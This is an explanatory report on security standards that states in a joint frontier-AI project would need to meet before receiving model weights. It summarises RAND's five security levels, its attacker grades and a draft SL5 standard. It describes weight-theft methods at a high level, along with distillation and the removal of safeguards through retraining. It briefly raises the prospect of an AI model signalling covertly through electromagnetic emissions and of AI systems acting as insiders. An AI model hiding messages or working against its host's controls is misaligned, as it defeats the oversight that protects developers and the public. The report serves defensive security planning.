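# Security standards a state must meet before it receives frontier AI model weights

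## What an entrant receives when it receives model weights

Security standards for AI model weights set how well a holder must guard a trained AI model before it may keep a copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, wrote a five-level scale for companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The same idea applies when several states develop or hold frontier AI in a joint project. The project's founding members have to decide which later applicants (entrants) may hold the model itself and which may only use it. They could require proof that an entrant's defences reach a stated level before granting it fuller access.

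### What weights are and what they cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a large AI model is a network of simple processing units in many layers, and that training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the model makes fewer mistakes. Each of these strengths is a number called a weight. The final weights hold nearly everything that training produced.

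RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained network, with its architecture and weights) from the system engineers create by building the model into a product. ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. A state that receives weights receives the model without any filters the maker runs around it in its own product. The maker can send those filters too, but the recipient can leave them switched off.

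An entrant that receives a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs very little by comparison. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output, though these figures are now old.

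To run the model, the holder needs chips and the architecture (the layout of the network before training) as well as the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, many staff need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The weights take up terabytes. A few ordinary disks can hold that much, but RAND still thinks the size helps the defender, because moving terabytes out of a guarded network is easier to notice or block than moving a design document.

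### Why nobody can recall a copy

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model, combine it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and share the result, all without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls publishing weights irreversible for the same reason.

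Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy keeps it. The safeguards built into the weights are also weak. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples undid protective techniques. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that once one person has done this, others can use the altered version without repeating the work.

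A treaty can oblige a state to delete the weights it received if it leaves the project, but the founding members cannot easily confirm that no second copy exists. Theft is also hard to detect, since the thief leaves the original in place.

It is uncertain how often model weights have leaked or been stolen. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

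However, the same report estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so the advantage a stolen model confers may fade fairly quickly. The model's capacity for harm does not fade, and if it is dangerous when stolen, a year is a long time in which to misuse it.

### Three ways to share a model

A founding member can share a model by giving the entrant a full, readable copy of the weights, by placing machines on the entrant's territory that hold weights the entrant cannot read (encrypted hosting), or by keeping the weights at home and answering the entrant's queries (remote access).

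| | Full copy | Encrypted hosting | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | The entrant's machines, in readable form | Machines in the entrant's territory, in encrypted form | A founding member's machines |
| Can the entrant run the model unmonitored? | Yes | Only if the owner leaves monitoring out | No |
| Can it retrain the model? | Yes | Only through functions the owner allows | Only through a service the owner offers |
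| Can it study the model's inner workings? | Yes | No | No, only the outputs |
| Can the owner end access later? | No | Yes, if the machines need the owner's keys and resist tampering | Yes |

A state has practical reasons to want a full copy of the weights. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, had to analyse an attack on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried frontier models that it could reach only through their makers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company. An intelligence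 or cyber-defence agency with only remote access would face the same two problems, refusals and disclosure of data to the provider, on more sensitive work.

Governments already run frontier models on their own premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The model and its host were both American, which makes this an easier case than a model that crosses a border.

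Encrypted hosting is meant to let an entrant run the model in its own facilities, and keep its queries in its own territory, while the founding members keep the weights to themselves. It relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The scheme works only as long as the chip can resist an owner with physical possession of it, time and a laboratory. RAND lists penetrating hardware security among the ways to steal weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Its list of the ten most important priorities ranks confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Both are listed as work to be done, so a joint project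 that used encrypted hosting today would be relying on unfinished technology.

Remote access gives the owner the most control, but a model's capabilities can still leak through it. A customer can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, warned that six AI firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The imitator gains some of the model's abilities but does not get its weights, and it depends on the original for each new advance.

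Outsiders can also gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was located. Although the headline describes a leak, this kind of access differs from the loss of weights because the company can close the entry point afterwards.

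### Tiers, and a security level as the price of a higher one

In a tiered project, each grade of membership has its own rights and conditions. The lowest tier might get remote access, the middle tier encrypted hosting, and the top tier a full copy of the weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a joint project that the United States would lead with its allies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a partnership of mid-sized economies, on the grounds that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. States without their own frontier models have a further reason to join a project, because releases of other countries' models have been restricted on security grounds, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes.

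If a higher tier requires a security standard, an entrant moves up only after an authority has formally accredited its sites, systems and staff as meeting that standard. Belfield suggested a similar bargain for hardware, under which a state could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A supplier can stop sending chips to a state that lapses. A state that is to receive a full copy of the weights, however, must pass the check before the transfer, because founding members that discover a failure later can withhold little except the next model.

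The founding members have a direct interest in the condition, because every extra holder is another place to steal the weights from. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 5% for one holder, about 23% for five and about 40% for ten. If one of the five holders instead has a 30% chance of loss, the total rises from about 23% to about 43%, and no extra spending by the other four could bring it below 30%. In practice the risks are not independent, since the same attacker may go after every member with the same tools, but the chance of at least one loss still can't be lower than the weakest holder's.

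### Spies and insiders

The condition has to cover both espionage from outside and insider threats. A foreign service may break into networks, tap cables, tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre or enter the building. An insider with authorised access may steal or leak the weights, commit sabotage, or help someone else do so. RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack model weights in nine categories, one of which concerns people and includes bribery, extortion and placing a recruit inside the organisation.

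Network attacks and insider threats often overlap, since a foreign intelligence service that cannot break into a network may find it easier to recruit someone who already has access. They still need different defences, because encryption and isolated networks do little against an employee whose job is to work on the model, and vetting staff does not fix flaws in the software. RAND's interviewees disagreed about how feasible many of the advanced technical attacks were, but they broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that countering them deserved significant effort.

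A current American prosecution involves an alleged insider, though not the theft of weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder around 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025. They allege that cameras showed him near the room on several dates and that he was not authorised to attend meetings there. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027. If the allegations are true, an ordinary employee's pass was enough to get a recorder into a room where executives discussed the company's research and its dealings with government,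 and the recorder stayed there for about two days.

The division between inside and outside is less clear for a host state, which has police, soldiers and intelligence services in the territory where the weights are stored. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker who works in secret, and warns that protecting weights will be much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a record of domestic operations. When the entrant is the host state, the agencies that would catch a spy are also the ones best placed to take the weights.

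### Security and trust

Security and trust are separate questions, because an entrant that can keep the weights from others might still misuse them itself, for instance by retraining the model for cyberattacks or by handing it to an ally outside the project.

A security level bears only on the risk that the weights are stolen. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded the misuse of legitimate access. A state with strict secrecy and strong counter-intelligence could earn the highest level and then use the model against its neighbours. A small democracy that nobody suspects of bad intentions could have the weights stolen within months. A project that checked only security or only trust would admit one of these states.

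Good security makes it possible to address the trust question by monitoring how members use the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this requires monitoring every running instance. If the weights are stolen, the thief can run instances that nobody monitors, even if every member is honest. The paper suggests keeping the weights at a few sites, with protection against insiders that another party can verify. But security measures that keep spies out can also keep partners from seeing what a member does with the model, and a state may cite its own security rules to refuse inspection. A project therefore needs other means of addressing the trust question, such as treaty obligations, monitoring of use, or a form of sharing that lets the owner end access.

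Even if the aim is only to prevent theft of the weights, a condition of entry works only if somebody can check it. States may struggle to audit one another's security, because defences against spies become less effective when outsiders learn their details, and a clean record may mean only that nobody has noticed a theft. Auditing is immature even for companies, and Gekker and colleagues put developing protocols for it seventh on their list of priorities. Older arrangements, in which states checked one another before sharing military secrets or inspected one another's nuclear material, offer evidence about what a government will let outsiders see.

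States outside the founding group may also be unable to reach the top security levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects measures such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities to take years. Governments have one advantage over companies, which is classified intelligence about threats, but small states have less of it and few of them make their own chips. If only founding members can reach the top levels, the condition permanently keeps every entrant out of the highest tier, whatever the treaty promises.

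## RAND's five security levels as conditions of entry

A project that makes security a condition of entry needs a scale to measure it. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. RAND wrote the levels so that AI companies and policymakers could discuss security in the same terms. It offered them as information for security teams and said they were not a standard, so a project that made them a condition of entry would be using them in a way RAND did not intend.

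### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four had previously worked at one. The others were six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND asked them about organisations that develop frontier models, not about states that receive them.

RAND began by sorting attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), according to the resources behind a single operation.

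| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure for the syndicate; for the insider, less money and skill but real access |
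| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

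RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. A state that holds a copy of the world's best model could well be the target of an OC5 operation.

RAND then listed 38 attacks. It included an attack if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. The experts then scored how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed at each attack. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus any specific defence that the attack consists of defeating. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief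 did not reach them.

Ten of the 38 attacks score above 1 for amateurs (OC1), 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, the category that includes insiders. For OC5, 20 attacks score a 5, including all five that work through people.

RAND put each defence in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack it counters. Eavesdropping and wiretaps, for example, score 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 across the five grades, so defences against them start at SL3, where RAND calls for routine searches for hidden devices. Reading a machine's secrets from its electrical or radio emissions scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so defences against that start at SL4. The final lists also rest partly on judgement, because RAND adjusted them in repeated consultations with the experts to allow for interactions between measures and the need for backups when one fails.

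### The five definitions

RAND defines the levels as follows:

- **SL1:** a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2:** a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks that take moderate effort or have no particular target (OC2).
- **SL3:** a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- **SL4:** a system that can likely thwart most of the routine operations that leading cyber-capable institutions carry out (OC4).
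- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the strongest of those institutions give top priority (OC5).

A system at any of RAND's first four levels will probably stop the attacks named in the definition, but SL5 requires only that somebody could reasonably claim the system would. A founding member that demands SL5 is therefore asking for a credible argument, and an entrant whose defences would fail could still provide one.

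A site that meets SL4 could also still be breached, because the level requires it to stop only "most" standard operations. For example, if a site has a 90% chance of stopping any one such operation, and foreign services mount ten independent operations against it over several years, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The definition of SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A condition meant to cover both spies and insiders must require at least SL3.

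### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 mostly require good ordinary practice, such as encrypted storage, hardware keys for logging in, guarded data centres and a test by an outside firm.

At SL3 the aim is to stop people who are allowed to use the weights from copying them. Staff work through software that doesn't let them read the weights. In one design RAND suggests, researchers can run any code on the server but can take out only 400 kilobytes of data an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 300 years. RAND advises assuming that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size, because a thief can compress it or take only part of it. Copying out a tenth would still take almost 30 years.

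SL3 also limits access to 100 people for the arrangement just described, 50 for direct work on an isolated network and 20 for making copies. All employees go through background checks, and those with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. An elite red team (outsiders who attack the system with permission) receives employee credentials to test what an insider could do.

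At SL4 the defender must assume that the attacker holds many zero-days, software flaws not yet known to the maker. RAND therefore does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The weights sit in a physically separate installation where phones are not allowed. Its cables have too little bandwidth to carry the weights out in any reasonable time, and simple purpose-built chips handle every connection to the outside. The organisation uses confidential computing where it is available, though RAND noted in 2024 that the versions in AI chips did not yet protect against physical attack. The organisation also needs about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level attackers, and it monitors people with direct access under a programme comparable to the one the American military runs for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

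SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. The first is a completely isolated network. Data rarely leave it, and only on small disks after several people have reviewed them. One expert told RAND that classified networks of this type still had about 300 unintended communications a year. The second is a tamper-proof hardware module that holds the weights, runs and fine-tunes the model, and has no means of outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such module. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and inspectors regularly check the machines for drill holes and swapped cables. Staff who might face threats get bodyguards and counter-intelligence support.

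RAND also asks for independent security layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the organisation believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. If each layer had a 20% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, an attacker would get through two layers 4% of the time, four layers 0.16% of the time and eight layers about three times in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. If there is a 1% chance that one person or supplier can undo all the layers at once, the overall risk is at least 1%, however many layers the holder adds.

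### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. According to RAND, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

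Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A joint project increases the number of people with access. If ten holders each gave access to as many people as RAND's SL3 allows, 1,000 people would have some access to the weights through the restricted software and 200 could copy them.

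If the levels were conditions of entry, two competent advisers could therefore inspect the same site and reach opposite verdicts, especially at the levels that would matter most. The experts also agreed more on which measures to list than on which contribute most to security, so an assessor would struggle to judge how much it matters if an entrant lacks three of them. RAND accepts that an organisation can reach the same goals by slightly different means, but holds that extra spending on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief will use the gap. An assessor would have to decide case by case whether an entrant had found a substitute or left a gap.

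The experts overwhelmingly agreed that all other measures should rest on modern, well-run security infrastructure, and that confidential computing was the most promising next step.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not currently possible and would probably take help from the national security community. It did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It suggested that developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years.

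That finding is now partly out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 sites that only run trained models, and it concludes that they could be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses data diodes (devices that pass data in one direction only) and relies on mathematical proofs that the critical components work as specified. It also limits connectivity, fixes the software and lets few people physically near the machines, which makes the sites less useful. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report claims that such a site is feasible, not that one has withstood attack, and it urges detailed design and prototyping.

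*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, argues for an accelerated effort to close the same gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for that level, and the next section examines it.

### A worked example

The ladder below is an illustration, not a RAND proposal. It uses RAND's scoring rule to match the three ways to share a model with the three upper security levels.

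| Form of sharing | Level | Reason for the level | Main things the entrant must build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | SL3, for the entrant's offices and accounts | Distillation and insider threats first become feasible at OC3 | Secure terminals, staff vetting, an insider-threat programme, outside red-teaming |
| Encrypted hosting | SL4, for the host site | Breaking into protected hardware and armed break-ins first become feasible at OC4 | A separate guarded installation, narrow connections, hardware that resists tampering |
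| Full copy | SL5, for every place that holds the weights | The weights are readable, and a founding member cannot switch them off | An isolated network, armed guards, trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

An entrant with only remote access never holds the weights, so most of the SL3 rules on storage don't apply to it. It must protect its logins, which a spy could use to distill the model. The founding member limits the number of queries at its own end. At SL3, RAND also asks for a security team of two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger, so an entrant whose AI agency had 1,000 staff would need a team of 50.

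Encrypted hosting requires a building, and the security team grows to about 100 people. At SL4, RAND wants the hardware to limit the data leaving the installation each year to a small share of the size of the weights, such as 5%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At six bytes a word, the whole country could receive about 260 words a second, enough for 26 people at a time if the model writes ten words a second for each. Output to analysts inside the installation does not count against the cap, so the arrangement would suit an intelligence agency with a few hundred users on site much better than a civil service. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them very useful, with little harm to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it.

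Hosting must also protect the user and the model's owner from each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in a paper on confidential inference, distinguish the confidentiality of the user's data from that of the model. Both depend on hardware that can prove which program it is running.

To hold a full copy of the weights, the entrant must build a second, completely isolated network where its engineers can retrain and study the model, working in pairs and under guard. Any wider use would need the tamper-proof modules. The entrant must also develop its software and hardware itself or obtain them from extremely reliable sources, such as a short list of suppliers that the national security community recommends, which is RAND's example. A state with no chip industry and a small security service would probably have to use a founding member's list, and would then be running its most sensitive site on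 equipment that another government had chosen.

The August 2026 design somewhat changes the order of the ladder. A site that runs a fixed model in isolation is close to encrypted hosting, and it does not allow the retraining and close study that are the main reasons to want a full copy. A project could therefore require SL5 for hosting today and find some entrants able to meet it, but RAND has not yet published an equally mature SL5 design for a full working copy.

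### Why a ladder for companies fits states badly

RAND wrote its security levels for a company whose government is friendly to it. At SL4, it recommends that the company have counter-intelligence agencies help monitor people with direct access to the weights, if possible. It also recommends that staff be able to report suspicions about a senior manager to an outside body such as the FBI. These safeguards may fail if the host state wants the weights.

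RAND warned that weights are harder to protect where intelligence services operate at home, and its scores for military takeover of a site show why. A takeover gets a 1 for every grade up to OC4 and only a 2 for OC5. The scores include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, and RAND points out that a takeover is enormously costly and likely to provoke retaliation. Most of these deterrents disappear for the host's army, because its soldiers are already in the country and the other members of the project may have little to retaliate with beyond cutting off cooperation. RAND's example is a domestic takeover in Myanmar, where the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

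A host state seldom needs force to obtain the weights. One of the 38 attacks RAND lists is access that the organisation's own leaders approve, often in secret, and RAND notes elsewhere that governments can compel suppliers by law or reach secret agreements with them. A government that can order the site's director to grant access can bypass guards, locks and vetting together, because the director controls all of them, so even eight layers of security are not independent safeguards against that government.

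The only defences that still protect against the host are those that work without its consent. Encrypted hosting is the main candidate, but RAND gave an OC5 operation a score of 3 for penetrating physical hardware security, which means a 40 to 60% chance of success with the protection in place. A host possesses the machines for years, so its chances may be higher. The 2024 score may be too pessimistic for newer hardware, but a founding member should want evidence of that before relying on it.

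The problem applies to founding members as well as entrants. One that keeps the weights at home is also a host state, and its partners are no better protected from its agencies than it is from theirs.

Some of the requirements are also hard to apply to a state in practice. If 5% of the organisation's headcount must work on security, the assessor has to decide whether "the organisation" means one laboratory, a ministry or every agency with access. A narrow definition makes the test easier to pass, but it leaves out officials who can give the laboratory orders. SL4 calls for a security team that can veto management decisions, but few governments would let such a team overrule a minister. SL4 also bars third parties from the protected installation. A company can follow that rule, but in a joint project it would keep out inspectors from the other members. Later sections discuss how an audit could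 work around it.

States have some advantages over companies, as many already run vetting systems, guarded facilities for secret material and counter-intelligence services. RAND expected that companies would need government help to reach SL5. A capable and honest host state may therefore reach the higher levels faster than a private firm. However, the levels don't measure honesty, and a coup or an election can bring in a less honest government after the weights have arrived. American researchers are still studying these risks from the sender's side. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* sets out a nine-month research agenda on the security risks of placing these data centers abroad.

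### Why the levels move

A site's security level can drop even if the site changes nothing, because RAND defines the levels by what attackers can do. RAND scored how feasible each of 38 attacks was in 2024 and judged that feasibility was likely to change very rapidly for seven of them: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI.

Access to a large stock of zero-days was not among the seven. RAND scored it at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, because it assumed that only large organisations could afford to find unknown flaws in bulk. If an AI system let one professional with $10,000 do the same, and the OC2 score rose from 1 to 2, RAND's rule would require defences against that attack at SL2. A site that met the old SL2 list would no longer meet the definition of SL2, even though its security measures had not changed. The requirements for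 higher levels would also change, since their attackers would have more flaws to use against each independent layer.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that such a shift is under way. Gekker and colleagues warn that more capable AI enables bad actors to find vulnerabilities and to launch or scale up cyberattacks, and that AI-generated code can put vulnerable software into use faster. This supports the direction of the change but does not measure how much more capable an OC2 attacker has become. Distillation is better documented, and RAND gave it a score of only 2, or a 20 to 40% chance, for OC3 and OC4. If the American agencies' warning of September 2026 about six firms based in China is right, that estimate now looks too low for a well-funded firm.

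AI may also add a kind of insider that RAND did not include, since its grades cover only people. A model that works as an engineer inside the site has an insider's access, but background checks every six months do not apply to it. Experts in the Gekker study ranked threat modelling of attacks by AI systems on their own host infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities.

AI can also help defenders. Gekker and colleagues want them to use it to write safer code and audit systems at scale, and a holder that finds its own flaws first leaves fewer for a thief. Making software flaws easier to find does little to help someone bribe a guard or raid a building, so the physical and personnel parts of a standard should go out of date more slowly than the software parts.

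A treaty can require either a fixed list of security measures or protection against a set grade of attacker. With a fixed list, an entrant knows exactly what to build, but the measures will protect less each year as attackers improve. A standard based on the grade of attacker keeps its meaning, but the entrant has to keep spending to meet it. A founding member can suspend remote access or encrypted hosting if an entrant falls behind. Before it hands over a full copy of the weights, however, it would need proof that the entrant can withstand attackers several years ahead, whose abilities nobody can forecast well.

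### Knowledge that people carry in their heads

A joint project has to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, as well as model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to these insights in July 2026. They can be worth as much as a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival that learned several years' worth of these insights could catch up using far fewer chips.

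The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five grades of attacker and lists 44 attacks. Insights differ from weights mainly because they can't be locked in one place. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can pass them on. Limits on data output, a major protection for a terabyte of weights, are nearly useless for insights. The experts also rated attacks through people, and those exploiting weaknesses in personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for all five grades of attacker, including amateurs.

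The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the part they need and few people know the whole. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers may have to work in shielded, isolated facilities, undergo government-standard vetting and accept restrictions on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting this information to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because it restricts everyday work.

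The insight levels supplement the weight levels. An organisation must first meet a suitable weight level, but it may aim for a different level on each scale, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The two are harder to separate in a joint project, because access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. An entrant with a full copy would gain some of this knowledge, whereas encrypted hosting, if it worked, would hide both the knowledge and the weights. If members develop models together, researchers from several states have to talk to each other, and each conversation weakens compartmentalisation. If a member later leaves, its partners can ask it to delete the weights, but its researchers will still remember what they learned.

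## The draft standard for the top level, and how far leading developers are from it

RAND defined SL5 by the attacker that a site must stop, but engineers also need requirements for the building, the chips and who may enter. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a first set of such requirements in version 0.1 of their SL5 standard. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group in which about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators do the technical work. The contributors they thank include Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

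### What version 0.1 covers

The draft standard assumes RAND's strongest grade of attacker, OC5. It is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research. Such a developer would gain more from using its models for research internally than from selling access to them, so it would lose less by cutting them off from the internet.

Besides the weights, the draft covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that go into a model, and the model's outputs. It also counts sabotage as a security failure, including poisoning the training data or shutting down the site.

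Version 0.1 includes only requirements that take years to prepare. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the American government's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds to that catalogue. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the American Defense Department's level for cloud systems that hold secret data. An entrant that met every requirement in version 0.1 would therefore still have much of SL5 left to do.

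### An isolated network with a narrower core

An SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can span several buildings, including a remote office, as long as every building meets the standard and encrypted links join them.

Inside this network, the machines that handle the weights directly sit in "weight enclaves". Training, running, retraining and studying the model all take place there. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may run interactive coding sessions inside an enclave. AI models that write and run their own research experiments do so in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

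Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is meant to hold even if every monitoring system misses the theft, but it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The draft standard sets no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attacker. It suggests ways to work within a tight limit, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only the outline of an experiment for a less capable model to complete.

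No network link may join two enclaves directly, and any transfer above the limit must be made on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data continually. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which couriers carry the training updates between sites once a day. Members of a joint project who wanted to pool their chips for training would probably have to put them all in one place.

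### Shielded rooms and chips that distrust their hosts

Every machine that can access protected information must be kept in a "Red Zone", a room built to the American rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also muffles sound. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, as well as any windows that safety codes don't require. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within fifteen minutes if the secret material in the room is locked away, or within five if it is not.

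Radio shielding and conditioned power supplies stop spies from reading the machines' activity from their emissions. Racks that process the protected models need another layer of shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The draft standard requires this layer because foreign intelligence services can extract secrets from emissions and an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying them.

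The AI chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Each chip carries a secret identity key from the factory, decrypts data only internally, encrypts its links to other chips and runs only signed code. It also controls which parts of its memory the host can read. If somebody tampers with the chip, it may erase its secrets.

### Five grades of staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts. Those at SenL-4 and above must also report travel and be interviewed, and vetters interview their references. SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

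Two authorised people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must hold SenL-5. Two people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone below SenL-5, including a visiting technician, needs a constant escort who holds that grade.

Laboratories could find it hard to staff their work under these rules. Every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone, so each researcher who uses one must either hold the top grade, SenL-5, or have an escort. The draft describes SenL-5 as a grade for custodians of the weights, so a laboratory with hundreds of researchers would have to raise most of them to that grade or employ many escorts.

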